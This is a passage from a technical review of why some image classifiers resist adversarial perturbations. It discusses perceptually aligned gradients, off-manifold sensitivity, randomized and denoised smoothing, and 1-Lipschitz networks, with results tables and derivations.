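In the adversarially trained network, many of the derivatives for the green channel are unusually close to zero. The gradient-penalised network shares this property only in part. Doubling the penalty on green to encourage this property lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%, so the property evidently does not itself make networks robust.

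### Training for aligned gradients

Edges are only a rough approximation of what people see. Researchers studying perceptually aligned gradients usually test whether changing an image to raise a class's score makes it look more like that class. This happens in adversarially trained networks but not in ordinary ones. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in classifiers made robust by averaging over random noise, so it isn't specific to adversarial training. These findings don't establish whether robustness causes the alignment or the alignment causes robustness.

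Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran the reverse experiment before the work on edges. They added a cosine loss that pulls the gradient of every class score towards a target for that class, again without penalising the gradient's size. Three of their targets are simple and point from the image x towards a representative r of the class: one arbitrary training picture, the class average, or the class member nearest to x.

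The fourth target comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate, with or without the class label, how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. The difference between the two estimates is the direction that makes the class more likely. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer ResNet under AutoAttack.

| Training | Unperturbed | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
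|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned, one picture | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned, class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned, nearest picture | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Every target makes the network substantially more robust, and giving the diffusion target more weight increases both alignment (judged by eye) and robustness. The best aligned network is almost as robust as an adversarially trained one under ℓ2 attacks, but much less robust than an ℓ∞ adversarially trained one under ℓ∞ attacks, possibly because the cosine is a Euclidean measure.

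Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, and STL has only 5,000 training images. On STL, alignment with the diffusion model gave 43.53% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet the benefit was much smaller, with 5.50% under ℓ∞ attacks and 25.21% under ℓ2 attacks.

These targets differ between classes, so a shared function can't satisfy them all, and the shortcut open to the edge loss matters less here. But the simple targets raise a different doubt. An arbitrary picture of a frog is hardly what a person would consider the right way to make a given horse more frog-like, and yet it works about as well as the class average. To see why it might, suppose that the gradient of every class score were exactly c(r − x), with the same constant c everywhere. The score would then be

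−(c/2)‖x − r‖² + constant

and the network would pick the class with the nearest representative, apart from the constants. The gap between any two classes would be a linear function of the image, with a fixed slope and no curvature. The cosine loss doesn't fix c, and real networks follow the targets only loosely, or they couldn't reach 79% accuracy with one picture per class. Still, the loss pulls them towards a very smooth classifier, even though it never mentions smoothness.

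The diffusion target may smooth the network in another way. Ganz and colleagues computed the target at a medium noise level, because its directions were perceptually meaningless with too little noise. Patterns that this noise hides can't contribute much to the target, and they probably include many of the faint patterns that an attacker can erase. This fits the feature view rather well, because the network learns from a target that favours robust features and becomes robust without training against an attacker. But adding noise is also a standard way to smooth a function, so training on this target doesn't distinguish between the two views.

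Alignment also improved networks that were already robust. When Ganz and colleagues added the diffusion target to TRADES, accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% under ℓ2 attacks, which TRADES had not trained against. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a later paper on attacks that reconstruct training data from a classifier, reports that the gradients used in these attacks generally look more recognisable in more robust networks. It cites Ganz and colleagues for the claim that the link between alignment and robustness runs both ways. That is a fair reading of the interventions, but we would also expect a two-way link if both properties came from the same change in the features a network uses.

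## Which directions robust networks stop responding to

A penalty on the size of the gradient treats all directions in pixel space alike, yet networks trained with it stop responding to some patterns and keep responding to others. In experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the penalty shifted sensitivity towards edges, although the objective had no term for edges. Such a network could be described as smoother or as using different features, so whether robustness comes from smoothing or from a change in features depends partly on how training produces this selectivity.

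### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradient as an image. For ordinary networks it looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They also ran PGD with perturbation limits up to 50 times those used in training. Attacks on an ordinary network produced a noisy copy of the original image, but attacks on a robust one often produced an image that looked like another class.

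Their explanation is that people don't respond to tiny perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them sees more like people do. This doesn't fully explain why the perturbations the network still responds to look like objects, because a network could ignore every tiny perturbation and still respond to large, meaningless ones.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images. They fitted a normal distribution to the images of a class, drew a starting image from it, and followed the gradient of a robust classifier towards that class. On ImageNet, the results had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a network built to generate images. The score probably overstates the quality of these images, because it is higher when another classifier labels images confidently, and adversarial examples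 often transfer between classifiers. The method did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares generated images statistically with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

The pictures show what the classifier uses, whether or not a person would use it. Santurkar and colleagues had trouble turning horses into zebras with an ℓ∞-robust classifier because the classifier relied on backgrounds rather than the animals.

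Starting from pure noise is a harder test. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran it on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, following the gradient until each network was 90% confident of a chosen class. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced only noise. The most robust networks produced recognisable animals for a few classes.

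They also estimated that the finished images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions for an ordinary network and 250 for the most robust ones, while real images of one class varied in 10. They propose that these extra dimensions give rise to adversarial examples. But an ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change to the starting noise, so its finished images are still nearly random noise, which varies in every direction. The number of dimensions may therefore be largely another measure of the network's sensitivity, rather than a cause of it.

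### Changes along and away from realistic images

Most settings of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture look like static. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible settings, and researchers often picture that part as a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Turning a horse's head or changing the light moves an image along the surface, so these changes are called on-manifold. Off-manifold changes move the image perpendicular to the surface and produce something that no camera would record.

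Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this picture to explain the selection. At an image x, they split random noise u into a part along the surface and a part u_off perpendicular to it. For a class output f, they then define relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A low ratio means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in f. They split the gradient in the same way and measure its alignment with the surface by

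‖∇_off f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Their first theorem states that the two ratios are equal when the noise is normally distributed and very small. Tiny noise u changes f by ∇f·u, and the average square of this change is the noise variance times ‖∇f‖². The same calculation gives the numerator, because only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes to the change caused by u_off. With larger noise, the curvature of the surface also matters.

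So a network that hardly responds to off-manifold changes has a gradient that lies along the manifold, and moving an image along this gradient changes it in a realistic way. But the theorem holds for any differentiable function, so it can't explain why robust training would produce such a network. It also concerns only proportions. Multiplying f by 1,000 leaves both ratios unchanged, so a very steep function can have perfectly aligned gradients.

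### Why an even penalty has uneven effects

The explanation comes from the training objective. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and a gradient penalty splits in two:

Loss + λ‖∇f‖² = (Loss + λ‖∇_on f‖²) + λ‖∇_off f‖²

The loss depends on the network's outputs at training images, which all lie on the surface. The network can only distinguish horses from trucks if its output changes somewhere along the surface between them, so shrinking the on-manifold part too much raises the loss. The off-manifold part doesn't affect the outputs at realistic images, so training can reduce it to zero without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues assume here that the network can adjust the two parts separately.

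Two coordinates are enough to see this. Suppose the first always equals the label, +1 or −1, the second is always 0, and the classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With a squared-error loss, training minimises

(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Without the penalty, training leaves w₂ at its random starting value. If that value is 3 and w₁ reaches 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.32 can change the label. With λ = 0.1, w₁ settles at 0.91 and w₂ goes to zero. Changing the label then takes a perturbation of length 1. The classifier uses the same evidence and is just as accurate, so smoothing alone accounts for the extra robustness here.

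Real images don't lie on an exact surface, and some directions in which they vary only slightly still help distinguish the classes. In the earlier model with two Gaussian classes, adversarial training greatly reduced the weight on such a direction, and accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell because the classifier lost useful evidence. Reducing this weight increases the classification loss, but not by enough to prevent the reduction.

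### Three regimes

Srinivas and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer ResNets. They trained each ResNet with one of four methods, using many strengths of each: a gradient penalty, random noise added to the images, a penalty on how much noise changes the output, or ℓ2 adversarial training. To estimate the surface, they trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Changing those numbers slightly gives 128 on-manifold directions at each image. They then measured how much random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length changed the ResNets' outputs.

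The results followed the same course whichever method they used:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than on-manifold, falling | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falls steeply |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible when the distribution of each class is known exactly. Accuracy falls steeply once on-manifold sensitivity starts to fall, as the argument implies it should. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that robustness benchmarks should distinguish the two kinds of sensitivity, and that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has.

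The experiment's criterion is weaker than the theorem's. Only 128 of the 3,072 directions count as on-manifold, so a network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would respond equally to both kinds of perturbation, even though about 96% of the gradient's squared length would be off the manifold. For half of the squared length to lie on the manifold, the on-manifold response would have to be about 4.8 times the off-manifold one. A network can therefore be in the middle regime while most of its gradient points away from realistic images.

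To measure alignment more directly, they compared the networks' gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable. The two were most alike in the middle regime, by a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The pattern was similar on a small-image version of ImageNet.

The main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of the gradients of all ten class scores, which a function shared by all the scores can distort, as it could the edge loss. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that adversarial training protects gradients from arbitrary manipulation because the attack depends on them. That may be right for the gradient of the loss, but a shared function cancels out of the loss even under attack, so adversarial training would not prevent this distortion. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the comparison with the gradient of the predicted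 class alone and saw no qualitative difference.

An autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers also can't reproduce fine detail. Anything it leaves out counts as off-manifold, even if it helps to predict the label. Some of the steep directions that attackers exploit carry information about the label, as Ilyas and colleagues found with their relabelled images. One could test whether those directions count as off-manifold here by keeping only the off-manifold part of each adversarial perturbation, relabelling the images in the same way, and checking whether a new network still learns anything from them.

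### Signal and distractor

A realistic change to an image, such as a different background behind a bird, can still be irrelevant to the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels, the distractor, statistically independent of the label.

They prove that the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier lies entirely on the signal. For class i, that gradient is

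∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x)·∇log p(x|j)

where p(x|j) is the probability density of image x within class j. On the distractor pixels, ∇log p(x|j) is the same for every class. The probabilities p(j|x) add up to 1, so the two terms cancel there.

One experiment tested whether robust networks behave similarly by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit at random. Noise on the letter disturbed an ordinary ResNet less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet.

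This supports the idea that robust training suppresses the response to distractors. It doesn't explain which signals a robust network relies on, because anything that predicts the label counts as signal, however fragile it is. In the earlier example with one strong and 100 weak coordinates, all 101 are signal. The Bayes-optimal classifier for unperturbed inputs has a gradient only along these coordinates, yet attacks on it almost always succeed, so alignment with it doesn't guarantee robustness.

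Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and that their diffusion model is only a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal classifier. They also note that their argument about the penalty concerns the surface of all realistic images, which can differ from the signal. The division into signal and distractor may also be trivial, because ordinary MNIST images have no distractor, and with many varied classes even the background is informative about the label.

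### Is selective smoothing a change of features?

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, attributes aligned gradients to the use of robust features. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) treats robust training as a prior over what a network learns. On this reading, a network that stops responding to some directions but not others has changed its features.

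In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested networks on images where they knew which part mattered. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. But the ordinary networks' input gradients were large on both halves, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients were large only on the digit.

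The ordinary networks were sensitive to the meaningless half because a digit could have appeared there. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of this effect for a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient can be equally large at every position where the signal might occur.

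Their simplest dataset shows why this makes a network fragile. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and all the others are 0. Adding up the first five classifies every input correctly, but an attacker who moves each of them by more than 0.2 can reverse the total. The classifier can withstand an attack of 0.35 if it first moves each coordinate 0.35 closer to zero, setting it to zero if it is already closer than that. The four empty coordinates then contribute nothing, and the informative one still contributes at least 0.3 in the right direction, so the classifier becomes robust to this attack while using the same coordinate as evidence.

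Shah and colleagues trained a network adversarially at the same budget of 0.35, and its gradient concentrated on the informative coordinate. So if a feature is a pattern in the data, selective smoothing need not change which features a network uses. If a feature is any function of the input, selective smoothing does change the features, but only because that definition counts the shrunken coordinate as a new one.

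The result also weakens the evidence from edges. An ordinary network's sensitivity to a patch of sky doesn't show that it was using the sky to classify the picture, so a shift of the gradient towards edges doesn't prove that the network now uses different information.

The evidence from natural images is less clear. Shah and colleagues kept only the pixels where a network's gradient was largest, or only those where it was smallest, and trained new networks on what remained. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. This difference could come from leftover sensitivity to places where an object might have been, or from a change in features.

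*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that perturbations made on robust networks reliably affect other networks, which suggests that the directions robust networks still respond to are widely shared. However, each perturbation was adjusted to have a given effect on the network it was made on, so those made on robust networks were larger, and they may transfer better simply because of their size.

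A drop in accuracy is probably the best sign that selective smoothing has removed useful evidence. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by about ten points. Smoothing only uninformative directions wouldn't require such a loss, although poorer generalisation or limited network capacity could also contribute to it. At the usual perturbation budgets, networks probably stop responding both to uninformative changes and to some fragile patterns that had helped them classify images.

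### Steadier explanations, except relative to the output

A saliency map shows how much each pixel affects the score of the predicted class, and the simplest kind is the input gradient. If robust networks respond mainly to the relevant parts of an image, their input gradients should explain their predictions well. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that this is only partly true. They trained some networks in the ordinary way, some adversarially, and some adversarially with a built-in filter that blurs the activations after an early layer.

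Adversarial training made the maps sparser, which means that fewer pixels accounted for most of the gradient. It also made them change less when random noise was added to the image. But it worsened their relative output stability, which is the largest value, over nearby images with the same predicted label, of

relative change in the map / change in the class scores

Lower values are better. The table gives the results for input gradients, including ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

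| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
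| ImageNette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, robust accuracy | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

The worse figures may come from how the ratio is calculated, rather than from larger changes in the maps. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator and raises the ratio even if the map is as steady as before. The numerator divides the change at each pixel by the pixel's original value, so tiny changes can produce very large numbers in a sparse map, where many values are near zero.

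Even if we accept the finding, it is compatible with selective smoothing. Srinivas and colleagues describe where the gradient points at one image, but the stability of an explanation map depends on how quickly the gradient changes between images. Bhusal and colleagues show for a single-layer model that the limit on this change depends on curvature as well as the size of the weights. A network can therefore have a small gradient in a sensible direction and still give unstable explanations. The filter improved output stability on Fashion-MNIST but left robust accuracy about the same, which suggests that the two can vary separately.

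Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate the maps. On a five-point scale for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, ordinary networks scored 2.08, adversarially trained ones 2.99, and those with the filter 3.33. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks, since a person can't tell from the map whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across vision systems, the similarity of internal representations to people's was not always correlated with robustness, which is another reason for caution about calling robust networks human-like.

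## Smoothness imposed by noise averaging or by network design

The robust networks described so far became smooth through training, which could also have changed their features. Two other methods guarantee smoothness whatever the network has learned. One averages a network's answers over random noise, and the other builds the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If smoothness were enough for robustness, either method should make a network robust without changing its features.

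### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, it makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image with colour values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 has a Euclidean length of about 14, whereas those perturbations have lengths of 1 or less.

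Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee possible without further knowledge of the base classifier. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

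For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies "horse" and 10% "truck". Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.12, or about 0.53.

The guarantee holds because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For any base classifier, then, the share of "horse" labels is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the share of "truck" labels is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the bounds meet at about 41% when δ has length 0.53.

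If each label's score is Φ⁻¹ of its share, every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L = 1/σ. The margin m is the gap between the top two scores, and R is the safe radius m/(2L). The Lipschitz bound depends only on the noise level, so the base classifier affects the guarantee only through the margin.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They then set p_B to one minus that bound, which would reduce the radius in the example to 0.42. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius at least that large, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The certified radii are fairly small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget, since changing every colour value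 of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

### Averaging a classifier or training it on noise

Cohen and colleagues also prove that averaging doesn't change the predictions of a two-class linear base classifier. The noise is as likely to push an image towards the boundary as away from it, so most copies stay on the image's side. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but also makes the vote closer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The fragile linear classifier that pooled 100 weak coordinates would still have 2.3% accuracy under attack after averaging over any amount of noise.

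In the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, by contrast, training on noisy inputs makes the classifier rely much less on the fragile coordinate. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the training inputs raises each learned variance by 0.25 and changes the weights from 1 and 20 to 0.8 and 0.77. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls from 98.7% to 88%, but accuracy under attacks of length about 0.29 rises from 37% to 78%, about the same as with adversarial training. In this model, the whole benefit comes from training on noise rather than from the vote.

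Averaging can help a deep network more than the linear classifier, because it can remove small pockets of wrong predictions around an image. But unlike the linear classifier, a deep network trained without noise may misclassify the noisy images being averaged. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones in a space of so many dimensions, so they trained their base networks on noisy images.

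### The same limit on slope, very different accuracy

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of base classifier: an ordinary network, an ordinary network behind a denoiser, and a network trained on noisy inputs. The denoiser is a separate network that tries to remove the Gaussian noise from each copy of the input before the ordinary network classifies it. The ordinary network's weights stay fixed.

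Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced this custom denoiser with a published diffusion model and applied it only once to each copy. The table gives percentage accuracy after the vote, with certified figures for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The last row uses larger classifiers pretrained on more data, so only the first three rows are directly comparable.

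| Base classifier | ImageNet, unperturbed | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Ordinary, behind a denoiser | 60 | 33 | 62 | 41 |
| Trained on noise | 70 | 52 | 77 | 45 |
| Larger ordinary network, behind a diffusion model | 82.8 | 71.1 | 88.1 | 63.0 |

At any noise level, the theorem puts the same limit on the slope of all four, yet their certified accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 4% to 71.1%. Averaging an ordinary network over noise produces a very smooth classifier that is nearly useless, because most of the votes are wrong. This kind of smoothness is clearly not enough. The base classifier must also use evidence for the label that survives the noise.

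With a denoiser in front, the ordinary network classifies 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly using the same weights, so it must be able to use some evidence that survives noise. Its failure in the first row therefore doesn't show that it learned only fragile features. Much of that failure probably comes from the unfamiliar look of noisy images.

The size of the classifier explains part of the gain in the last row. When Carlini and colleagues used a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 55.7%, still well above the 41% with a custom denoiser. They traced some of this advantage to training the denoiser on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier reached 60.1% accuracy on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the full range.

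More noise raises the radius that a clear majority can guarantee but also destroys more of the picture. On ImageNet, their method's accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, see a similar cost in adversarial training, which pushes a network to give the same probabilities everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the true probabilities change. They regard this as too much smoothness.

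### Does the denoiser remove non-robust features?

The noise causes most of the loss of faint patterns. Suppose a faint pattern shifts images of one class by 0.1 in some direction and images of the other class by 0.1 in the opposite direction. With σ = 0.5, a single noisy copy has the right sign along that direction only 57.9% of the time. No denoiser can improve on this, because its only input is the noisy copy.

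The pattern still counts in the vote, however. If the base classifier had only this pattern to use, it would label 57.9% of the copies correctly, which is a reliable majority when there are many copies. The vote would give the correct label, but with a certified radius of only 0.1, exactly how far an attacker would have to move the image to erase the pattern. When stronger evidence is available, a base classifier that handles noise well gives the faint pattern little weight, because the pattern is unreliable in any single copy.

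The denoiser turns a noisy picture into one that the fixed classifier can recognise. Salman and colleagues state that their denoisers have to remove only Gaussian noise, not the adversarial perturbation. They trained some to reproduce the original picture and others to preserve the classifier's label for it. The second kind gave higher certified accuracy, although its pictures had strange artefacts. Earlier defences used denoisers without adding noise or taking a vote, and stronger attacks broke them.

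Carlini and colleagues found that their denoised pictures were mostly faithful but blurry. Running the diffusion model for many steps, with fresh noise at each, gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because the model added details that could belong to another class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to errors that build up over the steps. A multi-step method without fresh noise did better than the single step, and at σ = 1 it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%. The sharper picture can't contain more information about the original than the noisy copy did, so the gain must come from presenting the same information in a form closer to the classifier's training images.

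Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images has a similar effect. It raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 63.8% for the smaller network and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the larger one. A fixed classifier can evidently use most, but not all, of the evidence that remains in the denoised images.

When noise and a denoiser are placed in front of a classifier, the whole system relies less on faint patterns, even though the classifier's weights stay the same. Whether this counts as a change in features depends on whether the denoiser is considered part of the model. A direct test would add the same noise and denoiser to a network trained on the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, in which mostly non-robust features predict the label. If the noise hides those features, the network's accuracy on real images should fall close to chance.

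Learning to remove noise may also favour robust features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the fixed internal features of diffusion models. The classifiers were meaningfully robust without full adversarial training, though less so than the best adversarially trained networks.

### The gradients of averaged networks

Kaur and colleagues found perceptually aligned gradients in noise-averaged networks. They averaged a ResNet-50 over noise with σ = 0.5 and changed ImageNet pictures, by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40, to raise the score of a chosen class. The changed pictures looked like that class. The changes tended to form a single coherent object with more noise and scattered parts with less. The alignment might seem to come from the averaging.

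But every base network they averaged had trained on noisy images or on attacks against the averaged network. They didn't test an averaged version of an ordinarily trained network, so the alignment could come from the training rather than the averaging. One of their checks gives some evidence for this, because using a single noisy copy to compute the gradient at each step worked nearly as well as averaging over the usual 20. That evidence is weakened by the procedure's 300 steps, since fresh noise at each step would average out along the way.

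Averaging may also matter by itself. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Daniel Smilkov and others that averaging a classifier's input gradients over noisy copies of the input makes its saliency maps much easier to interpret. Running Kaur's procedure on an ordinary network with and without averaging would help separate the two causes.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

No layer of a 1-Lipschitz network can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant L is at most 1. Computing the smoothness guarantee then takes only one pass through the network, and the safe radius for ℓ2 perturbations is m/√2, where m is the margin. The usual test uses ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, so an image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly with a margin above 0.2.

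Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture twice on CIFAR-10, changing only one number in the loss. One version reached 93.2% accuracy on unperturbed images, close to that of an ordinary network, but had 0.0% certified accuracy. The other reached 76.8% accuracy on unperturbed images and 61.7% certified accuracy.

That number, t, controls how much the size of the scores matters. Before computing the loss, training divides an image's scores by the sum of t and their standard deviation. When t is 0, the division cancels the scale of the scores, so a margin of 0.001 can give as low a loss as a margin of 1. When t is 0.1, tiny scores stay tiny after the division, and the loss stays high until the network produces larger margins.

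Like the rescaled linear classifier, a network can satisfy a strict Lipschitz bound and still be fragile if its margins are small. Suppose a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 0.02 on every test image. It can be perfectly accurate, but the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.014. A certified accuracy of 0.0% doesn't prove that an attack would succeed on every image, because the network could be much flatter near the images than its bound requires.

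### Low-magnitude patterns

Requiring large margins should push such a network away from faint patterns. To test whether CIFAR-10 has any useful faint patterns, Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. They then rebuilt the images from only some of the components and trained new networks on them. They used this method because they think defining a feature as any function of the input is too general to be informative about a dataset.

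| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| First 16 and all after 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy using components that contain only 2% of the variance. Goh had found no single component of CIFAR-10 that was clearly both useful and non-robust, but a deep network can evidently combine many weak ones. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy on these components alone is no better than guessing, even on the training images. This is because the network can't stretch distances, and the images lie too close together for it to separate them by the required margin.

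The contrast is clearest in the last two rows, where adding the faint components to the first 16 doubles the ordinary network's accuracy but raises certified accuracy by only four points. So limiting a network's slope while also requiring a margin changes which patterns it can use. The networks trained separately on each version of the pictures, so the table shows which components are sufficient, but not how much an ordinary network relies on the faint ones when it has all of them.

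Prach and Lampert conclude that certified accuracy is low mainly because there is too little training data. 1-Lipschitz networks can fit robust solutions. A simple one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even for perturbations of length 1, but did much worse on test images. Losing the faint components doesn't explain the low certified accuracy, since with only the first 512 components an ordinary network reaches 91% accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reaches only 61% certified accuracy.

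They use a constructed dataset to prove that such a shortage is possible. Each input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is some arbitrary function of them. One further coordinate equals the label times a tiny number δ. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a perturbation of length δ. A perfect robust classifier also exists, because the large coordinates determine the label. But the possible combinations of the large coordinates outnumber the training examples by at least 64 to 1, and the examples give no information about the labels of combinations they don't include. On average over the possible functions, no training method reaches 51% robust accuracy.

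A 1-Lipschitz network can use the tiny coordinate if its loss allows tiny margins. If the loss requires larger margins, smoothness then rules out this fragile feature but doesn't make the robust one easier to learn. The network can still fit the training examples robustly, but its predictions on all other inputs are no better than chance.

Real pictures are far less extreme, but more data still helps. Doubling the CIFAR-10 training data reliably raised certified accuracy by about five points. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite used a million extra pictures from a diffusion model and reached 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255. Averaging over noise can do better. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues reached 79.3% at the larger radius of 0.25. But averaging needs many thousands of passes per image to certify a prediction, and its guarantee has a small chance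 of being wrong.

### Averaging the representation

Instead of taking a vote on the label, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the internal representation. They start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other models to use, and scale each list to length 1. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the representation of an image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After an attack of ℓ2 length ε, the averaged representation has a cosine similarity to the original of at least

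2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. With c = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the similarity stays above about 0.75.

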